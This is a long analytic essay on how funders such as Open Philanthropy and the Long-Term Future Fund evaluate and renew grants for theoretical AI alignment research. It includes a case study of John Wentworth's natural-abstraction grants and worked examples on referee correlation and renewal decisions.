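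Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted several of the criticisms, including that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and wasn't particularly compelling on its own. He was interested instead in its relationship to another of the reviewed papers. The method in *Inductive Coherence* keeps probabilities logically consistent, so that if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than one. The other paper's method learns from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of pi, it considers a distant digit equally likely to be 3 or 5. The simple ways of achieving each turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

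Reviewers who judged each paper by itself were likely to miss its main value. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking the researcher which results belong together and sending them to the same reviewer. Context was also missing when the external reviewer called the program's running time a serious defect. Soares considered the program progress because the existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all.

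Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two questions: how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without understanding the principles behind its reasoning, and whether basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. A referee's opinion of a proof doesn't help answer either question. He also wrote that the choice of problem depended on mathematical intuition, which had proved very hard to convey to the funder.

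### What one favourable review changed

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding, and the reviewer had a similar reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

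After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it found the claim that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" much more robust than before. It said it wouldn't generally make such a large grant to a laboratory for this reason alone. It already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and unusual perspective, though, and because it had since made more grants in the field, it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

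Open Philanthropy was betting on a small chance of a very large benefit, so it made sense to care whether any excellent judge believed in that chance. If it had averaged its reviews, one enthusiast among more than a dozen people would hardly have mattered. But a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. It didn't name the reviewer or say how many other people it had asked about logical induction, so outsiders can't judge how surprising the review was.

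### When several references count as one

Five favourable references are much weaker evidence if all five people work in the same office, because if one of them is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too.

A standard statistical formula shows roughly how much shared errors reduce the value of extra reviewers. Suppose *n* reviewers are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always make the same mistake. Their average rating is then as accurate as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 5 / 3, or about 1.7. A hundred reviewers with the same correlation would be slightly less accurate than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among alignment researchers, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. But an evaluator who has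 three references from close colleagues should probably look for someone outside that group before asking a fourth colleague.

Dependence between researchers' opinions is easiest to notice when they work for the same employer. In April 2019 the LTFF gave $30,000 each to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo for theoretical work that aimed to clear up basic confusions in AI safety. Alex Zhu, the manager who wrote up the grants, said he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with any of the three. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company with Srinivasan. MIRI researchers were to assess the quality of all three men's work, and a MIRI researcher had already recommended Girardo.

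MIRI was a reasonable choice, since few other organisations did this kind of research. But if its researchers shared a mistaken idea of what progress looks like, all three assessments could have been wrong in the same way. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave MIRI itself $50,000 in that round, so one group's view of the field influenced several decisions. The problem recurred in 2021, when Hubinger cited three researchers, including himself, in support of Wentworth, and all three worked at MIRI.

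Researchers who work for different employers can also share a school of thought. Open Philanthropy's staff had an intuition that safety research works best when it stays close to the latest machine learning, and they thought their technical advisers held a similar view. Advisers with that view were likely from the start to rate MIRI's logic papers low on relevance. They may well have been right, but their agreement would have been stronger evidence if they had disagreed with each other about where AI was heading.

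Dependence between referees is hardest to detect when it comes from a shared source of information. One of the Open Philanthropy reviewers, explaining why they doubted that self-reference would be a real obstacle, began by agreeing with an essay by Christiano, one of the four advisers. The reviewer had also considered the problem in detail independently, so they weren't simply copying him. Still, their views on this question should count as fewer than two independent opinions. In a small field, most referees will have read the same few posts and heard the same gossip about who is promising.

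Open Philanthropy reduced the problem by collecting written reviews before the day-long meeting, so reviewers had to give their opinions before hearing the discussion. A fund with less money can do the same by email. It could ask each referee how they know the applicant, which pieces they have read, and whether they have discussed the application with anyone. It could also ask what they did differently because of the work, which is harder to answer out of politeness than a question about whether the work is good.

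The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers were largely independent of its community, but this also meant they knew little about why it had chosen those problems. People who knew the community well enough to understand the choice had usually already taken a side. It is probably best to consult both groups and ask each only about what it knows. An outside logician can check a theorem and estimate its difficulty, while a sceptic within alignment research can judge whether the theorem would matter if it were true. Some disagreement is likely even then, since scientific reviewers often disagree about ordinary proposals.

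### Funding people you already know

References also affect who gets considered. In the comments on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the former manager who criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks called the result "insular funding". The LTFF found it easy to fund effective altruists and rationalists (members of an overlapping community interested in reasoning and AI risk), but was much less likely to notice promising outsiders. The managers were also more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation when considering large grants to new organisations. The critic had left for other reasons, but didn't return because they had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

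Turner benefited from having learned his mathematics in public on LessWrong, because by the time he applied, several people Habryka trusted had an opinion of his work. If an equally good theorist had never posted there, Habryka might have had nobody to ask. The fund would then have had to judge the work without outside opinions, which Habryka said he couldn't confidently do in Turner's case.

The former manager proposed hiring people with more time and less expertise, and giving them better training and support. They thought a fair number of people could do the job well, but conceded that they hadn't done the hiring. Someone from SoGive, a charity adviser, added that its junior staff had handled many decisions with common sense and a general knowledge of effective altruism, and that senior people had rarely wanted to revive an application the juniors had rejected. Parikh doubted the comparison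 because he understood that SoGive had considered 26 applicants, a tiny fraction of the LTFF's number.

Bergal was pessimistic because, in her experience, evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or missed a reason why one would be bad. She often couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. She was pretty confident that lowering the standard for managers would lead to worse grants in her view, though she said faster decisions might make up for it. Parikh added that grants which looked marginal to some people could look harmful to more experienced managers.

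For conceptual alignment work, the evidence supports her view about expertise. Open Philanthropy had far more money and time than the LTFF but still struggled to find people clearly qualified to judge MIRI's papers. A less expert manager would have to rely on references even more than Habryka did, and the obvious people to ask would be the same few researchers.

But a shortage of judges doesn't justify funding mainly the people they already know. A manager with more time could read an unknown theorist's proof sketch, pay a mathematician to check it, and only then ask an alignment researcher whether the result mattered. The LTFF's managers could rarely do that, so the former manager was probably right that lack of time was a large part of the problem.

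The funders that replaced the LTFF are staffed differently from each other. Lightcone Commons, like the LTFF, relies on evaluators who mostly do other work in the field. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expected many of the people Lightcone Commons funded to be friends and former colleagues of those choosing them, and thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. The Transformative AI Fund has full-time staff, which is closer to what the former manager wanted. In its launch announcement, EA Funds said it was looking for another grantmaker who knew the field well enough to have independent views. The fund's head will still need to ask someone else about a theorist's mathematics. Parikh is advising the fund, so some of those questions will probably go to people in his old network.

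## John Wentworth's natural abstractions grants, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025, funders gave John Wentworth six grants for his research, totaling about $753,000, and he published regular progress updates. The funders gave public reasons for only the three smallest grants, which total $115,000, so about 85% of the money has no published explanation.

| When | Amount | Source of the money | Stated purpose | Published reasons |
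|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | LTFF | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency | Two sentences |
| Spring 2021 | $35,000 | LTFF | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Four paragraphs |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | A private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation | Six months of general research | Two sentences |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | LTFF | A year of research on applications of natural abstraction | None |
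| 2023 | $200,000 | LTFF | Unclear | None |
| 2025 | $258,000 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support | None |

The funders' own reports confirm every figure except the $200,000. Zhang and colleagues didn't mention Wentworth in their report, which covers most of 2023, so that figure is less certain than the others.

### The first grant

Wentworth's first project was a theory of abstraction for embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and has to rely on summaries of it. Wentworth wanted to know what makes a summary good. He planned to work with real systems, which would give him quick feedback on his ideas.

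Habryka (2019) explained the grant in *November 2019 Short Grant Writeups*. Wentworth had attended a summer programme at MIRI, where he proposed research directions that excited researchers. Various alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. Habryka said one of the main reasons for the grant was that several top researchers had engaged seriously with the ideas Wentworth was posting on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

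That was decent evidence for a $30,000 grant. Anyone could read the posts, and good researchers had thought them worth arguing about. But Habryka didn't say what had excited people, or what Wentworth would need to show a year later. The fund was short of time that round and kept all its explanations brief.

### Hubinger's three arguments

By the spring of 2021, Wentworth had argued in his post *Alignment By Default* that natural abstractions gave some chance of an AI turning out aligned without much special effort. His next project was to test the underlying hypothesis. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Hubinger gave three reasons for paying him another $35,000: the project was exciting, Wentworth's earlier work had earned him some freedom, and good judges thought highly of him.

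Hubinger was excited about the research because he expected a better understanding of abstraction to help people see how AI models work internally. He also thought that whether alignment by default is true mattered a great deal for the field's strategy. But he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much on that question, and he treated the question's importance mainly as a sign that the research was pointed in the right direction.

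This is a little odd for a grant meant to test something. Hubinger seems to have wanted the theory Wentworth would develop along the way more than a yes or no answer at the end. The theory may well have been the better thing to fund, but that preference meant the test's result would be a poor measure of whether the grant had worked, and Hubinger didn't suggest another measure.

He would have supported Wentworth even without liking the project, because he thought Wentworth had earned the "sort of tenure" that he also extended to Cohen. This is sensible because a part-time fund manager is often a bad judge of which strange idea to pursue, and someone who has chosen well before is probably a better judge.

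University tenure has safeguards that Wentworth's lacked. A committee usually awards it after several years and asks for letters from people outside the department, and the professor then knows that the salary will continue. Wentworth's tenure depended on whoever read his next application. A researcher who has to reapply within a year or so may not feel very free, even if the evaluator has generous intentions. Hubinger also didn't say what would end Wentworth's tenure.

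The strength of the argument depends on the record behind it. Hubinger cited *Alignment By Default*, his favourite of Wentworth's posts, and many others he thought were quite good. He didn't mention anyone who had used the posts to solve a problem, or any sceptic they had convinced. A record like that shows that the evaluator likes the researcher's work, which is some evidence of quality but could also mean that the two share the same mistakes.

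Habryka later made a similar argument for Alexander Turner, and I find that version more convincing. In the LTFF's *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), he explained a $220,000 grant to Turner, whose choice of research directions he still disagreed with pretty strongly. Turner kept getting more insight out of those directions than Habryka had expected. Habryka thought it was more important to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong than work whose effects he was already sure of. It is harder to win over a skeptic than someone who already likes the work, so a skeptic's change of mind is stronger evidence that the research is good.

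Hubinger's remaining argument was that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about the work. He considered MIRI researchers a good group to consult about agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. All three worked at MIRI, so their opinions were worth less than three independent ones. Hubinger had already used his own opinion twice, once about the project and once about the earlier posts, so this argument added only Garrabrant's and Demski's.

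Garrabrant and Demski had written the best-known introduction to embedded agency, so they were well qualified to judge whether Wentworth was making progress on it. But people who write an introduction to a problem generally think it is worth solving. Hubinger didn't cite anyone who understood the mathematics but doubted that it would help with alignment, though such a person's opinion would have been the most useful addition.

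Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one didn't score it. That is strong support, but the fund didn't say how many of the four had read Wentworth's posts and how many were relying on Hubinger. If most were relying on him, the scores mainly show that they trusted him. All three of Hubinger's arguments also partly depend on his liking for Wentworth's writing, so a reader who doubted his taste would have to discount each of them.

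### The test that became a theorem

Wentworth described the project in an April 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro*. He divided the hypothesis into three claims: that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away; that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. He wanted to build a program that would take a detailed simulation of a system and return its natural summaries.

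This was an unusually clear target for a conceptual project. For example, given a simulation of every atom in a bouncing ball and the air around it, the program should return something like the ball's position, speed and spin, without being told there is a ball. If it returned something no person would recognise, that would count against the hypothesis.

By the end of the summer, Wentworth's main result was the Telephone Theorem, which he named after the party game. If people in a long line whisper a number to each other, and each person garbles it but keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even, the hundredth person will have almost no idea what the original number was, but will know whether it was odd.

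The theorem generalizes this. If M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth person hears, the information Mₙ carries about M₀ can't increase along the line, because each person hears only the one before. It also can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. After that, everyone further along must pass on intact whatever still gets through. In the gas example, energy gets through but the positions of individual molecules don't, which helps explain why different observers might settle on the same summary.

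But the theorem doesn't provide the program. Someone simulating a billion molecules knows from the theorem that the surviving information must be conserved, but still has to find it.

More than four years later, Wentworth hadn't reported a result that would settle the hypothesis. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he still listed as an open question how to work out a system's high-level laws efficiently from its low-level details. He also described an obvious way one might test whether different minds converge, by training several neural networks with different designs on images or video and checking whether they represent the same things. He gave no findings from such a test.

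In its summary, the fund said the 2021 grant was for testing an empirical claim. The grant produced useful theory but did not establish whether the claim was true. Hubinger might reasonably have been satisfied with that, but a donor who had read only the summary might not have been.

### General research and wider influence

Hubinger recommended another $50,000 at the end of 2021, for six months of general research. In the LTFF's *December 2021* report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, he wrote that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him. He acknowledged that this grant was more open-ended than the earlier ones, but thought Wentworth was experienced enough for that to be a good idea.

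He no longer cited the case for a particular project or the other referees, and now relied almost entirely on the tenure argument. He didn't say in his two-sentence explanation whether the tools existed or what had happened to the test. He may not have asked, or he may have left the answers out because the explanation was so short.

The LTFF passed this grant to a private funder because general research might have included work that a charity wasn't legally allowed to pay for. The fund said it intended to make similar grants itself in future. Bergal listed this grant among those that had looked most exciting in advance, so the referral wasn't a sign of doubt.

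In the same round, the fund gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka had little information about Eziz but supported the grant because he thought Wentworth's work was some of the most promising in alignment and wanted more people to join it.

Other grants soon relied partly on Wentworth too. In 2022 he was one of seven mentors in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that received $316,000. In March 2023 a team applied for $167,480 to study how to detect dishonesty in AI systems. None of its members had an established research record, but the evaluator, Thomas Larsen, said that strong references from Wentworth and the researcher Colin Burns made him a lot more excited about the proposal.

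Larsen also praised some work by Joseph Bloom as a possible first step towards "retargeting the search", Wentworth's name for finding the part of an AI that plans and giving it a different goal. Larsen had found Wentworth's idea useful for judging somebody else's research, which is better evidence of its value than a compliment in a reference. But if the fund had overrated Wentworth, it was now repeating the mistake in grants to other people.

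### A large renewal without reasons

In September 2022 the LTFF gave Wentworth $180,000 for a year. Bergal and colleagues listed the grant in a long table, described it in one line, and didn't say who had evaluated it.

The sum was about five times the 2021 grant, but that doesn't show that the fund's opinion of Wentworth's work had risen as much. The 2021 grant may have covered a shorter period. In the same report, Habryka also explained that he had been setting stipends by starting from industry pay minus 30%, and that he thought self-employed people generally needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. A fund that adopts this rule could pay a theorist far more without changing its opinion of the theory, though nobody has said whether the rule was applied to Wentworth.

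We don't know how much of Wentworth's writing from that year the managers read before renewing the grant, or how long they spent on the decision. Habryka did explain a second $100,000 grant to Kosoy in that report, again relying largely on other people's opinions of her work, but his reasons may not apply to Wentworth's grant. Hubinger's reasons from 2021 would also fit, but he had left the fund by the time the report came out and may not have evaluated the grant.

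The description is still useful for comparing the planned research with what Wentworth later did. The plan was to work on applications of natural abstraction, but by his own later account, he spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on a new piece of theory. He may have had good reasons for the change, and an evaluator handling the next renewal should have asked what they were.

### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They separated the claims Wentworth had made across many posts and worked out formal proofs of his main results, including the Telephone Theorem. Then they explained what they thought was missing.

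Their main criticism was that the theorems didn't yet support the most important claims. The theorems were about infinite limits, such as a message whispered down an endless line of people, but real systems are finite and people form concepts about objects right in front of them. The theorems also described information in the world without showing that a mind would learn it or how the mind would store it, which are the crucial questions for alignment. The critics also thought that Wentworth's statements were too imprecise, that he had done few experiments, and that he hadn't engaged enough with existing research.

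All of this would have been very helpful to an evaluator. The critics had taken the ideas seriously enough to prove them, so nobody could dismiss their criticism as uninformed. They had also identified gaps that Wentworth could try to close, which gave the next evaluator something specific to check.

A funder could have commissioned a similar review. The LTFF gave $25,000 in April 2022 for an evaluation of alignment theory agendas, and $26,000 in January 2023 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment agendas. The grant entries don't list the agendas. The second review cost about a seventh of Wentworth's 2022 grant, which seems cheap for a funder that expects to support the same theorist for several years.

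Chan became a part-time guest manager at the LTFF and helped Zhang and colleagues write their report. If the fund made the $200,000 grant during the period the report covers, its managers may have been able to consult a colleague who was one of the best-informed critics of Wentworth's theory. Money was also tighter by then, and the fund's acceptance rate fell to 19% from 37% in the previous period.

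None of this shows why the fund paid Wentworth. The managers may have decided that he could close the gaps or that the critique didn't matter, or they may not have discussed it. Chan didn't necessarily oppose the grant, since people often criticise research they want to see continue.

### Natural latents

The mathematics Wentworth published afterwards is the part of his reply that an evaluator can best check. He and David Lorell developed the idea of a natural latent. A latent variable is something you don't observe directly but use to explain what you do observe.

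Suppose you flip a coin with an unknown bias 2,000 times, and record the first 1,000 flips on one sheet of paper and the rest on another. The bias is a natural latent for the two sheets because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** if you already know the bias, reading one sheet doesn't help you predict the other.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the bias from either sheet alone, usually to within about three percentage points.

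Suppose Alice and Bob summarize the sheets separately. Alice's summary, *A*, satisfies mediation, and Bob's summary, *B*, satisfies redundancy. Anyone who knows *A* can then work out *B*. This is because the two sheets are independent given *A*, but Bob can calculate *B* from either sheet alone. So given *A*, *B* must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single fixed value. If both summaries satisfy both conditions, each can be worked out from the other. For example, Alice's summary might be a percentage and Bob's the equivalent betting odds.

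The conclusion still holds roughly when the conditions hold roughly. Write *X₁* and *X₂* for the two sheets, *H* for uncertainty and *I* for shared information, both measured in bits. Then

*H*(*B* | *A*) ≤ *I*(*X₁*; *X₂* | *A*) + *H*(*B* | *X₁*) + *H*(*B* | *X₂*)

The left side is how uncertain you remain about Bob's summary once you know Alice's. The right side adds up the errors in the two conditions. If each of the three terms is 0.1 bits, Alice's uncertainty about Bob's summary is at most 0.3 bits. The bound holds for sheets of any length, so it answers the objection about infinite limits.

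The idea can fail, for example if you flip the same coin only twice. The bias still explains everything the two flips have in common, but you can't work out the bias from one flip. No summary meets both conditions exactly. The result guarantees that two minds agree if they both use natural latents, but it doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, or that a brain or a neural network will use one that exists.

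An evaluator could test the idea on an everyday concept, such as "oak". If you cut an oak into pieces, you can identify the species from the DNA in nearly any piece, so redundancy holds. But the pieces also share features that the species doesn't explain. For example, a drought two summers ago may have left a narrow ring in both the trunk and a thick branch. You could add the drought to your summary, but then you couldn't work out the whole summary from a leaf that grew this spring. You could leave out the leaves, divide the tree differently, or compare many oaks instead of the parts of one. Each choice may give a different answer, and somebody has to explain why one of them is right.

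I think this is a real advance over what Wentworth had in 2021. The argument is precise, and someone who has taken a course in probability can check it in an evening. It also rules out two minds both finding a natural latent for the same data but ending up with unrelated concepts. But it is still mainly a result about information in the world. Wentworth wrote in the 2025 update that the theory explains a lot about what information has to be passed around and much less about how to represent it. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised the same problem nearly three years earlier.

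### The 2025 grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth in 2025, and a separate $230,000 for Lorell. It had already awarded $200,000 of Wentworth's $258,000 as a speculation grant, a type of grant it makes before the assessors finish the round, so the full process added only $58,000.

The fund divided its assessors into three groups and published how much each group recommended. The main group recommended $108,000 for Wentworth, the group for freedom projects recommended $120,000, and the group for fairness projects recommended nothing. The other $30,000 came from an average of all the assessors' preferences.

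Two of the four publicly named assessors in the main group, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, worked at MIRI. They may have supported Wentworth, as referees from MIRI did in 2021, but the fund doesn't publish what each assessor thought of each application. The larger share of the funding came from the freedom group, and neither of its named assessors worked at MIRI.

The grant was for general support of research led by Wentworth, so it isn't clear that the assessors meant to fund natural abstractions. They may have liked natural latents, or may have wanted him to try something else. The same round included a $140,000 recommendation for Kosoy's research group, which suggests only that some assessors were willing to fund theory.

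### What Wentworth reported next

Wentworth's overall plan has barely changed since the 2023 version of *The Plan*. He wants to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that people can read an AI's concepts reliably enough to retarget its search.

His daily work has changed more. In the 2025 update he wrote that he and Lorell had published some further work on natural latents that year, but had mainly been looking for "the next foothold", a search he described as "wide open, very exploratory". He called natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one anybody had found on the core problem.

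Wentworth also said that natural latents might help somebody identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for describing a gas, but that they provide little information about the law connecting those variables. He added that there was not yet a good way to go from the variables back to a realistic arrangement of molecules. He understood even less about how trained neural networks come to represent the patterns in their data. He pointed to an earlier post as a rough example of the kind of result he wanted there, but said it was probably the wrong approach.

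This update is candid, but it would be hard to use in deciding on a renewal. In 2021 an evaluator could have asked to see the program. At the end of 2025 Wentworth was looking for an idea he couldn't yet describe. That may be the right thing for him to do, but he could spend a year on it and have nothing to show. He wrote that he gets feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems, which is close to what he proposed in 2019, so an evaluator could fairly easily ask for a list of the systems he has tried, including those where the mathematics didn't fit.

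Several readers criticised the update in the comments. One argued that concepts such as love and humour probably depend on having a human mind, so an AI might share our concept of a tree but lack the concepts we would most want it to care about. This reader also thought that Wentworth had tried to build a general theory from too few examples, and that he treated a particular tree and the category of trees as the same sort of thing. The reader said they had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024.

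Another objection concerned Wentworth's question of why people describe so many systems with boxes joined by lines, and whether this format is natural for high-level descriptions in general. A commenter suggested that people draw simple diagrams because they can't keep track of many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. If the commenter is right, the popularity of these diagrams is evidence about human memory, and a mind with a better memory might not use them.

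The harshest commenter estimated that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed about as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, then said that 1,000 was possible. The same commenter thought Wentworth was very likely among the top ten people in the world for publicly displayed understanding of alignment. Another commenter wasn't sure that Wentworth's mathematics was significantly useful, but ranked his philosophical work on alignment third, after that of Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

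Hubinger meant his tenure argument for researchers in this position, whose readers admire them but doubt their current project. An evaluator who shared these commenters' views could reasonably fund Wentworth for another year, hoping he would come up with something better than natural latents.

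## Deciding whether to renew and on what terms

The evaluator decides whether to renew a grant based on the update, some published work and a few opinions from other researchers. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question session of December 2020, someone noted that few independent researchers seemed to get a second or third grant. Gleave replied that the fund would renew a grant only if the researcher had made strong progress and working independently was still their best option.

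### Why the second grant is harder to get

Gleave expected most grants not to lead to renewals, because many paid for a career change or a one-off project. He also said the bar for renewals tended to be higher. The fund practised hits-based giving, so it would pay for projects that would probably fail, but it didn't want to pay again for one that was clearly failing.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fund gives 100 new theorists $50,000 each for a year. Twenty of them are strong, and each produces research worth $200,000 a year to the fund. The other 80 produce nothing useful. The fund has spent $5 million on research worth $4 million, and it will lose another $1 million every year if it keeps renewing everyone. If it can identify the 20 strong theorists and renews only them, it will spend $1 million a year on research worth $4 million.

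The first year was therefore worth funding mainly for what the fund learned about the theorist. In this example, the work alone justifies the cost of a grant only if the theorist has at least a one in four chance of being strong. A newcomer with a one in five chance can still be worth funding, because the fund may discover someone it will want to support for years. The case is weaker for someone whose chance is still one in five after a year, because the fund has already had its best opportunity to find out whether they are strong.

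One manager made much the same point in Zhang's question session of September 2023. For many of the people the fund narrowly decided to support, the manager expected the benefit to come mostly from the chance that they would prove surprisingly good at alignment research, and less from their work on the first grant.

Under Gleave's answer, strong progress earns a renewal and clear failure rules one out, but a theorist who has spent a year on corrigibility often has neither to report. Byrnes would have been in this position in 2022. Evaluators who require strong progress will reject such theorists, but those who wait for clear failure may fund them indefinitely, because theories rarely fail clearly.

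The managers disagreed about the other condition, that independence is still the person's best option. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about perverse incentives in established organisations, especially universities, so they were more willing to fund people outside them.

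Someone in the December 2020 session objected that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was only weak evidence against a person. Bergal agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed, but he saw the grants as a bridge for people an organisation would probably hire within a few years. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow than have a large share of the field working alone. The objector replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations didn't have AI safety mentors either.

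The best option for a theorist may not be the best one for their research. A company might offer better pay, colleagues and supervision, but assign the theorist to something other than corrigibility. It helps to ask which jobs the applicant could realistically get, and whether any would let them continue the research.

Gleave's condition also means that a grant can succeed without leading to another. He argued that employers avoid risky hires because firing people is bad for morale, and that a period of funded independent work gives these candidates a portfolio. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders.

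### Two renewals

The Long-Term Future Fund first gave Collman $10,000 in November 2019, for work on debate as a way of supervising AI. Gleave explained Collman's second grant, of $25,000, in the fund's *September 2020* (2020) report. The fund had received positive feedback on Collman's work, and he had begun collaborating with Beth Barnes at OpenAI. Gleave thought this showed that Collman could make progress alone and work with established researchers.

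All of this is outside-view evidence. Gleave didn't say what Collman had found with the first $10,000 or whether he agreed with it. He hoped the new grant would lead to research Collman could show to employers or other funders. Less than a year later, he supported a third, larger grant without a detailed write-up to judge.

Part of Collman's plan was practical. He was going to help Barnes test debate on human subjects, build simplified environments for it, and evaluate machine learning algorithms in them. A theorist working on the definition of corrigibility has no such tests to run, but collaboration is a useful sign for both kinds of work. Barnes had her own work to do, so her willingness to spend time with Collman was probably better evidence than a compliment would have been.

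In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Eth said he supported Tegan McCaslin's third grant, of $80,401, mainly because of what she had produced with the first two, though he had some doubt that working independently was her best option. She was asking ambitious questions about what we can learn about AI from biological evolution. He thought academics would mostly avoid these questions as too speculative, and few people in effective altruism were studying them either.

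Because this was a third grant, Eth also described three dangers of working independently for a long time, partly for the benefit of other researchers. The largest was that the research would lose touch with the field's real concerns and become nearly worthless. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects and skills, and good work may get less attention than it deserves because no organisation is circulating it.

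He saw no sign that McCaslin was losing touch with the field. She had already shown unfinished work to some senior researchers. He advised her to share more of it but didn't make that a condition of the grant.

A reader could check McCaslin's claims about bird and primate brains against the biological evidence. In conceptual alignment research, the theorist chooses the problem, writes the definitions and decides what counts as a solution. This makes it harder to detect when the work has stopped addressing the problem it was meant to solve, even as it becomes steadily more elegant. An evaluator can ask the theorist to name someone who would act differently if the work succeeded, then ask that person whether they would.

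If hardly anyone has read a theorist's work, the evaluator has few people to ask about it and may mistake obscurity for poor quality.

Grantmakers may renew a grant after an unproductive year if the grantee's earlier work was good. When the fund renewed Robert Miles's grant for making videos about AI safety in September 2020, Habryka noted that his average number of views seemed to have grown fivefold. A few years later, the fund gave Miles another $121,575. He had gone about a year without a new video, though he had recently released a long one. The fund had been consistently happy with his earlier work and thought his other projects, such as advising researchers on communication, were still worth funding. A theorist with an equally good record could reasonably ask for the same patience after an unproductive year, but would find it harder to prove that the earlier work was good without easily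 countable results such as video views.

### How much a good update should change your mind

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 invented theorists are strong. If 70% of the strong ones send a good update at the end of the year, and 30% of the weak ones also do because they write well or have misjudged their own progress, the evaluator receives 14 good updates from strong theorists and 24 from weak ones. A good update therefore raises the chance that its author is strong from 20% to about 37% (14 in 38).

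That is enough to justify renewal in this example, where the break-even chance was 25%, but most researchers whose grants are renewed will still be weak. Without a good update, the chance falls to about 10%.

Suppose the evaluator asks another researcher, who has read the work, about each of the 38 theorists. The researcher praises 70% of the strong theorists and 30% of the weak ones, regardless of how good their updates were. That is about ten strong theorists and seven weak ones, so the chance that a praised theorist is strong rises to 58%.

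If the researcher giving the reference has only read the update and repeats its claims, all 38 get a favourable reference and the chance stays at 37%. Most references are probably somewhere in between. If the researcher repeats the update half the time and judges independently the other half, a favourable reference raises the chance to 43%.

We can also use these numbers to estimate what an independent reference is worth. Renewing all 38 theorists would cost $1.9 million and bring in $2.8 million. Renewing only the 17 with favourable references would cost $850,000 and bring in about $1.96 million. The fund therefore gains an extra $210,000 from the 38 references, or about $5,500 each, which is much more than an hour of most people's time costs. It also loses about four strong theorists whose references happened to be unfavourable.

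Updates on theoretical work may be less informative than this. If 55% of strong theorists and 45% of weak ones sent a good update, receiving one would raise the chance that a theorist is strong from 20% to only 23%. The fund would then lose money by renewing based on the update alone. Adding an independent reference of the same quality as before would raise the chance to 42%, so the decision would depend on the reference.

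The evaluator also has to avoid counting old evidence twice. If a theorist got the first grant because of three excellent posts, the starting estimate already includes those posts, and only what the evaluator has learned since that grant should change it.

### From scores to a decision

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications instead of calculating probabilities like these. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, August 2023) explains the procedure. One manager, called the principal investigator, assessed the application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

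The scores were less precise than they look. Managers were mainly judging how likely an application was to deserve funding, so they took less care over obvious cases. A theorist whose score fell from 4.5 one year to 3.5 the next hadn't necessarily done worse work.

Suppose three managers give a theorist +5, +2 and +1, for an average of about 2.7. That would have been enough in the spring of 2023, when the threshold was 2.5. By August the threshold was 2.9, and the same scores would have led to a refusal.

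When managers disagreed sharply, they could vote. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 application from Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people getting into AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers who had examined it closely weren't convinced it met the bar. They worried that the group was working on too many projects and that poor websites would give newcomers a bad impression of the field. The managers voted on the application, and it passed.

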